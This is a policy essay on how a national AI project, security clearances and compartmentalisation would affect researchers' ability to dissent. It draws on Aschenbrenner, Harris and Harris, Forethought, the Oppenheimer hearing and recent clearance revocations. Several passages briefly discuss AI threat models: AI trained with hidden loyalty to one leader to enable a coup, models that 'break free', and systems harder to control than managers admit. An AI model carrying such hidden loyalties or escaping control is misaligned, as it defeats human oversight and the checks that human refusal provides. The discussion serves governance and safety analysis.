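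Situational Awareness contains no procedure through which these researchers could object to a decision. It treats employees partly as a risk, because unvetted ones "could go rogue unnoticed". Aschenbrenner gives an example of a hard choice in which safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle the matter, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to decide whether to delay. The people who took the measurements would know best how worrying they were, but he doesn't explain how their doubts would reach the top.

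The most official endorsement came that November from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation specifically calls for authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of others in suppliers' queues. It does not address who would work on the programme, what secrecy they would accept or how they could dissent.

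Elsewhere in its report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns that China has "few remaining avenues for dissent", and that hardly anyone could now dissuade Xi Jinping from actions that risk a catastrophic conflict. The commission did not apply this reasoning about why dissent matters to the programme it recommended.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives staff much more attention. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. They suggest a public-private partnership supervised by the Energy Department. Most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run the work day to day.

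Researchers on the project would answer detailed questions about their travel and where their relatives live. They would hand over personal phones and laptops for review, and might have to move to a remote site. The authors expect many to put up with this because they see their work as a calling. The authors also want a faster way to vet foreign talent, because a senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad.

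This is the only one of the three proposals that deals directly with dissent. Its authors had heard from insiders that executives dismissed security warnings and that laboratories were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. They therefore want strong whistleblower protections for researchers who tell the project's leaders that a system may be harder to control than their managers admit. They also propose a duty to report problems, an oversight team that talks to technical staff "directly and constantly", and a full-time official for AI control. This official would have deep technical knowledge, some authority over development and direct access to the project's leaders. Employees with bad news could then take it to someone able to understand it and act on it, which is rare today.

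The protections are weaker if the danger comes from the project's leaders. Harris and Harris say that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might have more power than any leader in history. They want the project to answer to elected representatives, but they do not say whether a researcher could complain to one, or who would hear a complaint about the person in charge.

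Another of their recommendations could undermine the protections altogether. To "avoid wrongful termination lawsuits", they want an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss people over background checks. A manager could then use a doubtful check to get rid of a critic, who would have little chance of proving the real motive in court. The proposal does not specify which rule would prevail if a whistleblower also failed a check. The public version redacts part of the passage on what to do with researchers who fail.

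### American policy in December 2026

The United States does not have a national AI project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones he examined were holding up, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not started a project under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so Aschenbrenner's main prediction could still come true.

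Instead, the government has made looser arrangements, some of them confidential. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems. In early August, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that officials and companies were working out safety measures in private. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

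In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked President Trump for the text of the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Such secrecy is also a problem for employees, even if none of them needs a clearance, because they cannot tell whether their employer has broken a promise they have not read. California's SB 53 protects people who report breaches of that law, but a secret voluntary commitment is not part of it. To be protected, an employee who reports a broken commitment might have to show a serious danger, which is harder than showing a breach.

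In late September, AI chief executives signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the accord has since led to plans for outside auditors. Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the president said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Executives and policy staff will presumably represent the companies. Harris and Harris heard repeated complaints that some laboratories use such people to filter what officials learn.

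*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, giving it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk, including a part on "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems.

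That system could make whistleblowing more effective, since it creates an office whose officials expect bad news and have some reason to understand it. But it relies on companies to report. An engineer whose employer keeps quiet will need their own way to reach those officials, and Stan does not mention one.

The government can also push companies towards its own priorities without owning them. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company under enough of this pressure could end up doing its core research under government direction before anyone announced a national project. The secrecy rules for its staff might change gradually, with each new contract.

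### Leaving, and threatening to leave

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond to an organisation they think is going wrong. Hirschman argued that they can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives their complaints time to work. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might otherwise leave.

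AI researchers have been able to quit their employer and keep working in the field. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024, warned publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Resignations like Leike's hurt the old employer because it loses a researcher and a competitor gains one.

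The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 worked the same way. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and their letter to the board mentioned the offer. In a single national project, researchers could threaten to stop working, but not to continue the same work elsewhere.

Employees of a single national project could still resign and find other work, but they would have to leave the frontier of the field and would still be bound by secrecy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that its main charge was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.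 He later moved into medical physics. He sacrificed a great deal by resigning, but because nobody at Los Alamos heard the reason, his resignation probably changed no one's mind at the time.

China may already offer a milder example. Harris and Harris cite reports that the AI company DeepSeek required some employees to hand in their passports because they knew information that might be state secrets, and that local governments phoned recruiters to tell them not to approach its staff. DeepSeek is a private company with several domestic rivals, so a state can evidently restrict employees' ability to leave well before it centralises the work.

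Having several companies in the field also has a drawback for dissenters, because a customer that one refuses can go to another. After staff protested against Project Maven in 2018 and about a dozen resigned, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's policy for almost seven years, until the company dropped the promise in February 2025, but other contractors took on the Maven work and the Pentagon still got its software.

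In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged their own companies to refuse the same uses. They argued that officials were relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the company had rushed, and it added wording against domestic surveillance, an improvement the dissenters may have helped bring about. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the agreement.

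A single project would have no such substitute, so a refusal by most of its staff could stop the work. It might also keep its critics. Hirschman observed that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson might have kept arguing from inside if they had had nowhere else to go. This is an argument for centralisation that people who worry about dissent tend to overlook.

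This point is weaker than it looks, though. In August 1981, more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike against the federal government, the only large employer in their profession. Strikes by federal employees are illegal, so President Reagan dismissed them and barred them from returning. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept a reduced service going while the government trained replacements. The controllers had rare skills and strong solidarity, but they lost because the system could keep running without them and they could not work as controllers anywhere else.

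AI researchers employed by a private contractor would be in a better legal position than the controllers. But the project would still have to need them, and they would have to know who their colleagues were and what they thought. Security compartments would make that knowledge difficult to get.

### When AI does the research

AI has already taken over much of the work that once made these employees hard to replace. Insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI was writing up to half of the code at their laboratories, and they expected that share to reach three quarters by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. If an engineer refuses to build something, an AI agent may build it the same day.

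In a footnote to Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner writes that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He gives this as a reason not to trust private companies, but the director of a national project would have the same AI workforce and need human cooperation just as little.

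Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that enough refusals can defeat them. AI that can do those jobs would remove this obstacle, particularly if its developers trained it to be loyal to one leader, hid such a loyalty inside it, or gave a small group sole access to it. They propose, among other remedies, training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. This would replace some of the protection that human refusal now provides, as long as honest people controlled the training and others could check it.

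If automation lets 30 people supervise work that once took 1,000, each of them sees more of it, and a single resignation may be harder to make up for. But a director can choose 30 people for their loyalty much more easily than 1,000, and there are fewer witnesses if something goes wrong. Harris and Harris quote a researcher who thought that OpenAI's most advanced work might one day be in the hands of its president, Greg Brockman, alone.

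All of this suggests that staff have more bargaining power now than they will later. If they want firm rules about dissent in a future project, it would be better to ask while managers still find it painful to lose employees.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's case for one government project is mostly about power. He thinks no CEO should command something as dangerous as superintelligence, any more than a private citizen should command nuclear weapons. Courts, elections and a professional military have long restrained American governments. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", which fairly describes what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials. He also wants Congress to know about the project, whereas it largely did not know about the Manhattan Project.

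He also counts "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" among the restraints on government. This is a form of dissent, and it works because generals have a recognised duty to refuse such orders and they command the people who would carry them out. Situational Awareness includes no equivalent duty for researchers. Theirs would need to cover more than illegal orders, because a decision to train a system that nobody knows how to control would probably be lawful.

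The fullest reply is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) from Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*. Its researchers find it very unclear whether centralisation would do more good or harm, but their best guess is more harm, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no domestic rival, would work more closely with the White House and might share less of its technology with everyone else.

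One of their reasons is that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise to recognise malpractice and an incentive to expose it. Today an employee who resigns can explain a concern to engineers at another laboratory, who can often tell whether it makes sense. Rival laboratories also have commercial reasons to test each other's released models and publicise what they find. If all the experts work for one project, a whistleblower has to persuade judges, legislators or journalists who have never trained a frontier model, while the project's own experts dispute the claims.

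Forethought's researchers accept that a single project could start with strong checks, but doubt that they would last. A company that doesn't share its technology loses customers, whereas a national project would share it only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse. Aschenbrenner could answer that the American constitution is also only a set of rules, and it has survived. But courts and legislatures can restrain only what they know about, and in a secret project they would depend heavily on insiders to tell them.

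Centralisation could also help safety staff because, as far as domestic rivals are concerned, a single project would remove the excuse Coxon described, that a competitor will go faster if one company slows down. China would still be a competitor, however, and Forethought points out that a government that had centralised the work to win a race would find it politically harder to pause. The commission's phrase "racing to and acquiring" suggests the kind of mandate a cautious researcher would be arguing against.

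The two sides also disagree about security. Aschenbrenner thinks that private companies probably cannot withstand full-scale Chinese espionage, and that this alone justifies a government project. Forethought's researchers, who say they are not security experts, see no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide strong protection to several companies or require it of them. They add that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If they are right, the United States could get most of the security of a single project while companies still compete for staff.

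They also argue that centralisation is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a second project could still pay for itself if AGI revenue were more than twice the training cost. Competition law discourages monopolies, and the government can get what it needs through contracts.

The public argument has since spread well beyond AI researchers. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take the technology away from "oligarchs". Thierer (2026) takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a joint project between governments. Such a project could leave a dissenter with even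 fewer places to go, depending on how many countries joined.

Some designs fall between the extremes. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. A researcher who fell out with the project could at least find related work at one of them. Another option is to keep several developers but require each to get approval from a central body before it trains a much more capable system. Staff who lost an argument inside their own company could then try to persuade the central body, and could look for work at another developer if that failed.

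Several well-protected companies would probably be better for dissent than one project, but by less than one might expect from the number of employers. If all of them did secret work for the same government, a researcher would need that government's permission to work at any of them, and officials could bar the researcher from all of them by withdrawing that permission.

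## Security clearances and the power to revoke them

In the United States, a researcher would need a security clearance to do secret work. A clearance is the government's decision that a person may have access to classified information, and the government can revoke it. A company can request a clearance for an employee but cannot grant one. If it took on secret AI work, it would lose some control over whom it could employ, and its researchers would depend on officials they might never meet for their clearances.

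### From sponsorship to appeal

People can get a clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a job that needs one. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and may interview neighbours and colleagues. Some agencies add a polygraph. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is now trying to have AI make many small decisions and pass them up to a human.

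An adjudicator then decides, using the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017. They cover subjects from allegiance and foreign influence to debt and alcohol. Adjudicators must consider the whole person, including the motive for any bad conduct, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The Security Executive Agent is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, so the person who leads the administration's AI task force also sets the rules on who may see classified information.

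Clearance holders stay under continuous vetting, in which software checks criminal, financial and other records for new problems. They must also report foreign travel and contacts. If a concern turns up, the agency can suspend their access at once, before anyone has decided whether the concern is justified.

An agency normally has to explain in writing why it is revoking a clearance. Under a 1995 executive order, the holder can then hire a lawyer, ask for the documents behind the decision, reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel. Employees of defence contractors can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). This procedure would probably apply to most AI researchers if their companies became defence contractors. But an agency head can withhold any part of the 1995 procedure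 by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security.

### Guidelines that could catch a dissenter

None of the 13 guidelines treats criticism of a policy as a reason to refuse a clearance. The allegiance guideline covers sabotage, espionage, terrorism and the use of force or illegal means to influence the government, so it clearly does not apply to a researcher who argues that a model is too dangerous to launch. But several other guidelines list conduct that often accompanies dissent.

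| Guideline | Conduct that can raise a concern | How it could apply to AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| B: Foreign influence | Contact with foreign relatives, friends or colleagues that creates a heightened risk of pressure | Discussing a danger with safety researchers abroad |
| E: Personal conduct | Releasing proprietary information; "disruptive" behaviour; breaking a written commitment to an employer | Describing a failed test to an outsider; organising a protest; breaching a confidentiality agreement |
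| K: Handling protected information | Disclosing protected information to the media or other unauthorised people; looking at material beyond one's need to know | Talking to a journalist; opening another team's results to check a suspicion |
| L: Outside activities | Paid or voluntary service with a group that analyses, discusses or publishes on protected technology | Advising an AI safety organisation |
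| M: Use of information technology | Storing sensitive or proprietary information on an unauthorised system | Saving evidence for a complaint on a personal laptop |

Guideline K covers company trade secrets as well as government secrets. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in September 2026 had held clearances, the allegation against them could also have started a clearance review, even if nothing they handled was classified. Contractors must report adverse information about their cleared employees to the government, so a manager could be the one who reports a critic they are in a dispute with.

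Most cases are more mundane. FEDCAS's *Personal Conduct*, a page from a commercial service for clearance applicants, reports that about 30% of contractor hearings involve personal conduct, and most of those concern lies or omissions on the questionnaire. Adjudicators can excuse a lapse that was minor or resulted from unclear instructions. But no clause in the guidelines protects lawful dissent. They forbid discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but do not mention political or professional opinion. A dissenter has to look for protection in separate rules against retaliation.

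### Why revocation is worse than dismissal

Revoking an engineer's clearance bars them from every job that requires one, whereas an engineer who is only dismissed can apply to the company's competitors the next day. The revocation affects jobs at other companies because the Security Executive Agent requires adjudicators to record their decisions in databases that agencies across the government use. The engineer usually has to wait at least a year before trying to get a clearance again.

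Most frontier work was still unclassified in December 2026, so a researcher who lost a clearance could still work at any large developer. That would change under a national AI project, or if every leading company did its core research for the government.

Dismissal is also easier to challenge than the loss of a clearance. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ordered the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let intelligence officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their dismissal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to reconsider, but the officers have still got further than most people who lose a clearance can expect to, for reasons that date from the Cold War.

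### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Oppenheimer and most of the other members warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. President Truman ordered the work to proceed a few months later.

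Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser and made enemies, among them Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets. In December the commission suspended his clearance and gave him a long list of charges. Most of them concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

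Some of the charges were serious. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943, partly to protect a friend, about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. He could have resigned quietly but chose to contest the charges.

A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its members had spent days reading FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing what it heard to Strauss. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

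The board found Oppenheimer loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was "sufficiently disturbing as to raise a doubt" about his future role. On June 29, a day before his consulting contract would have expired, the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, but for different reasons. Its majority said it was not relying on his advice about the bomb, and cited defects of character and his associations.

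Retaliation through clearances is hard to prove because the stated reasons can be true even when dissent influenced the decision. Oppenheimer's policy advice had made him enemies, appeared among the charges and influenced the board. But the final reasons for revoking his clearance left it out, and several of them were true. A cleared AI researcher with a foreign spouse and one careless email could have the same difficulty proving retaliation.

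In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos had protested in 1954, without effect. We cannot infer from one case at the height of American anti-communism how often this happens, and contractors' employees have since gained better rights to question witnesses. But Oppenheimer lost despite having a hearing, good lawyers and dozens of witnesses, which is more than many people receive today.

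### What courts will review

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not examine whether the refusal was justified. It could examine only whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, and whether a transfer was feasible. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the executive branch is responsible for predicting who might betray secrets. They left Congress free to set a different rule.

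Lower courts have read *Egan* broadly. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an FBI employee who had lost his clearance and then his job sued under the First and Fifth Amendments and employment discrimination law. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the appeals court in Washington unanimously refused to hear any of these claims, holding that *Egan* bars even constitutional challenges to clearance decisions. According to FEDweek, the court has allowed one narrow exception, for constitutional challenges to the methods officials use to gather information about a person.

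Officials can also do harm by never deciding on a clearance. HRD's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* describes a case in which an immigration agency withdrew a job offer after the applicant had waited a year for a clearance. He alleged that officials had stalled to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Disability Discrimination/Retaliation (7th Cir.)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another appeals court held that *Egan* blocked this claim too, because a judge would have to examine the clearance process to decide it.

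### The rules against retaliation

In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids officials to use a clearance decision to punish a whistleblower. Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014, at 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. Researchers at an AI company with classified contracts would therefore have some protection.

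The ban covers lawful reports to certain officials, including agency heads and inspectors general, and reports to Congress through official procedures. The employee must reasonably believe that the report reveals a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This last category is useful to AI staff because a dangerous training run may be legal. The ban does not protect employees who discuss classified work with a journalist or with an outside evaluator who is not authorized to know about it.

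Under the 2014 law, an employee wins by showing that the report contributed to the decision, unless the agency proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. The agency only has to show that this is more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence), and whoever judges the complaint must give the "utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. Under California's SB 53, a developer accused of retaliating against an employee must meet a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence. Senators have since proposed applying that standard to clearance cases.

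An employee who wins a complaint can get the clearance and job back, with back pay and, under the 2014 law, up to $300,000 in damages. The complaint goes first to the agency that made the decision, and then to a review by inspectors general. The law does not let the employee take it to court. An employee also cannot use this procedure to challenge a suspension that lasts a year or less while the agency investigates. An AI developer might release several generations of models in a year, so a suspension could keep a critic away until the disputed decision no longer mattered.

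Few figures on outcomes are public. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in the whistleblower's favour in only one case, which took 742 days. The complaints covered every kind of reprisal, and some were surely unfounded, so these figures do not measure how often agencies misuse clearances. Still, they give potential whistleblowers little reason to rely on the complaint procedure.

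The law also leaves a gap at the top. It restrains agency personnel, and does not mention the president.

### The revocations of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of Joe Biden and his family, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, former congresswoman Liz Cheney and others he named, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). He said their access was no longer in the national interest. In August he revoked the clearances of another 37 current and former officials, some of whom had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

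Trump's order of April 9, 2025, against Chris Krebs went further. Krebs had led the government's cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and had publicly rejected claims that the vote was rigged. Trump revoked his clearance and also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, whether or not they had criticised anyone. These organisations included the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where Krebs was an executive. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its staff held clearances. Krebs resigned from the company within a week, saying the fight would take his full attention.

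An AI company with government contracts could be far more vulnerable than SentinelOne. If hundreds of its researchers held clearances, an official could halt much of its work by revoking those clearances because of one outspoken employee. We can only infer that a company would respond by silencing its critics, but managers and colleagues would have a strong reason to ask them to keep quiet.

On the same day, Trump ordered the revocation of Miles Taylor's clearance. Taylor had left the first Trump administration and written extensively about the president's failings, and he says he lost his clearance because of that criticism (Taylor, 2026, *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance*). The practice continued in August 2026, when the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary, alleging that he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar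 gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. He plans to sue alongside other people who say they lost their clearances without due process (Stassis, 2026, *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*).

The most useful court ruling for a dissenter came in a case brought by Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list who represents whistleblowers. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) notes that his clients include the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the revocation against Zaid. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* summarises the reasoning. Courts may not second-guess a judgement about whether somebody is a security risk, but Zaid was challenging the way the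 government had revoked his clearance, without any individual assessment. Ali found that the revocation was probably unlawful retaliation for Zaid's work, denied him due process and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

In the same opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cited four earlier rulings in favour of law firms that Trump had targeted in similar orders.

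The government appealed in all five cases, and the appeals court heard them in May 2026. A Justice Department lawyer told the judges that they could not review the revocations even if the president had targeted all Catholics or all Asians (Curriden 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). The lawyer said the same would apply if someone lost a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The judges pressed both sides on the national security reasoning behind the law-firm orders (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*). They had not ruled by June. If they accept the government's argument, a researcher who lost a clearance for calling a model unsafe would have no case in courts bound by the ruling, even if the government openly stated that motive.

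Even if Zaid wins, the ruling may help AI staff less than it seems to. Zaid succeeded because the president had acted publicly, against a list of people, and without any process. An agency that wanted to remove a critic could open an ordinary review, cite Guideline K and follow every step, and could then rely on *Lee v. Garland*. The government also left open the possibility of revoking Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

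### Who could still do frontier work

Requiring clearances would change who could work on these projects, even if none were ever revoked. Under the 1995 order, only American citizens can hold a full clearance. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular purpose, but under Defense Department rules that access can't include Top Secret material. RAND's strictest level for protecting research insights would place a similar restriction on access to the most valuable discoveries.

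The citizenship rule would exclude fewer researchers than the share Harris and Harris heard were foreign-born, well over half, because many have since become citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Those who are now American citizens could apply, but under Guideline B, close relatives in China would count against them regardless of their own conduct. Agencies also cannot clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Cannabis is legal in California, where most of the large developers are based, but federal law still restricts it.

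No study has measured whether the remaining staff would object less, so what follows is inference. Some researchers would refuse to apply because they dislike secret or military work. These researchers are probably more likely than average to challenge their employer. An all-American staff might also find it harder to question a race against China. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, was a Polish citizen. Leo Szilard, who organised a 1945 petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, came from Hungary and had become an American citizen only two years earlier. Two examples are weak evidence, but people with ties to more than one country may notice different dangers.

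Clearance requirements could also remove one pressure to keep quiet, because a staff of citizens would not fear losing their visas. A researcher on a temporary work visa who loses a job may have only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Clearances also don't guarantee obedience. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, had one, and so did Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence. On balance, the departures and the new fear of revocation seem likely to make open objection rarer, though how much rarer is very uncertain.

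### Vetting without a clearance

Some security researchers want vetting that falls between an ordinary background check and a clearance. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who did not rank it among their ten most important priorities. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security.

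This would be better for foreign researchers than a rule that excludes them all. American law already discourages companies from imposing such a rule on their own, because employers generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees in favour of citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary visas lack this protection.

Whether a researcher could appeal depends mostly on who makes the decision. If a company did its own vetting, *Egan* would not apply, and a researcher who suspected retaliation could sue under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law. But the company would not have to offer the hearing that a defence contractor's employee can request. If it used an outside firm for the background check, federal law would entitle the researcher to a copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors before the company acted on it. This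 would help a researcher correct a mistaken criminal record, but would be much less useful for challenging a manager's opinion that they are unreliable.

The Security Executive Agent also applies the 13 guidelines it uses for clearances to "sensitive positions". These include jobs in which contractors supporting an agency could seriously harm national security, even without access to classified information. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended *Egan* to sensitive positions in a case about two Defense Department employees, an accounting technician and a manager at a military grocery store. If officials classed AI research jobs as sensitive, the government could judge researchers' reliability, with the same limits on outside review, even if their work involved nothing secret.

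Nuclear power stations use a better model. Their operators must vet everyone who works unescorted in protected areas, and federal rules require them to give rejected workers the reasons, let them submit more information and provide an impartial internal review. In 2012 an appeals court allowed union members to take these decisions to an independent arbitrator. Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for loosening employment law so that AI staff can be screened more strictly, and that precedent also supports giving those staff an appeal.

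## Compartmentalization and who can see a danger

A researcher with a clearance can see only the compartments of secret work that their job requires. The boundaries between compartments therefore limit what each researcher could object to. They matter most when recognizing a danger requires knowing what two different teams are doing.

### Drawing the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments so that a spy or hacker who gets into one learns only what is in it, and so that fewer people know all of a company's most sensitive techniques. They leave the number of compartments to each company. As examples, they suggest separating research prototypes from finished systems, existing capabilities from future research, or general advances from those "specific to potentially dangerous capabilities".

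Some of these boundaries would hide what a worried employee needs to know. If a company separated work on existing capabilities from future research, employees who had seen the current model misbehave might not know what the company was developing next. If it isolated its work on dangerous capabilities, most of its researchers might not know that the work existed. Whoever draws the boundaries therefore has a large influence on which employees know enough to object.

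Enforcement gets stricter at each insight security level (ISL), from managers' discretion at ISL2 to computer-enforced membership lists at ISL3, separate encryption keys at ISL4 and separate buildings at ISL5.

### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company called FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe that produces equally capable models with much less computing power, which saves hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen works on another team, which selects training data, and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

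If FrontierOrg has no compartments, Dr. Chen messages a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. At ISL1, she can open the training team's files and read the recipe herself. At ISL2, she can't open those files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who provides a summary.

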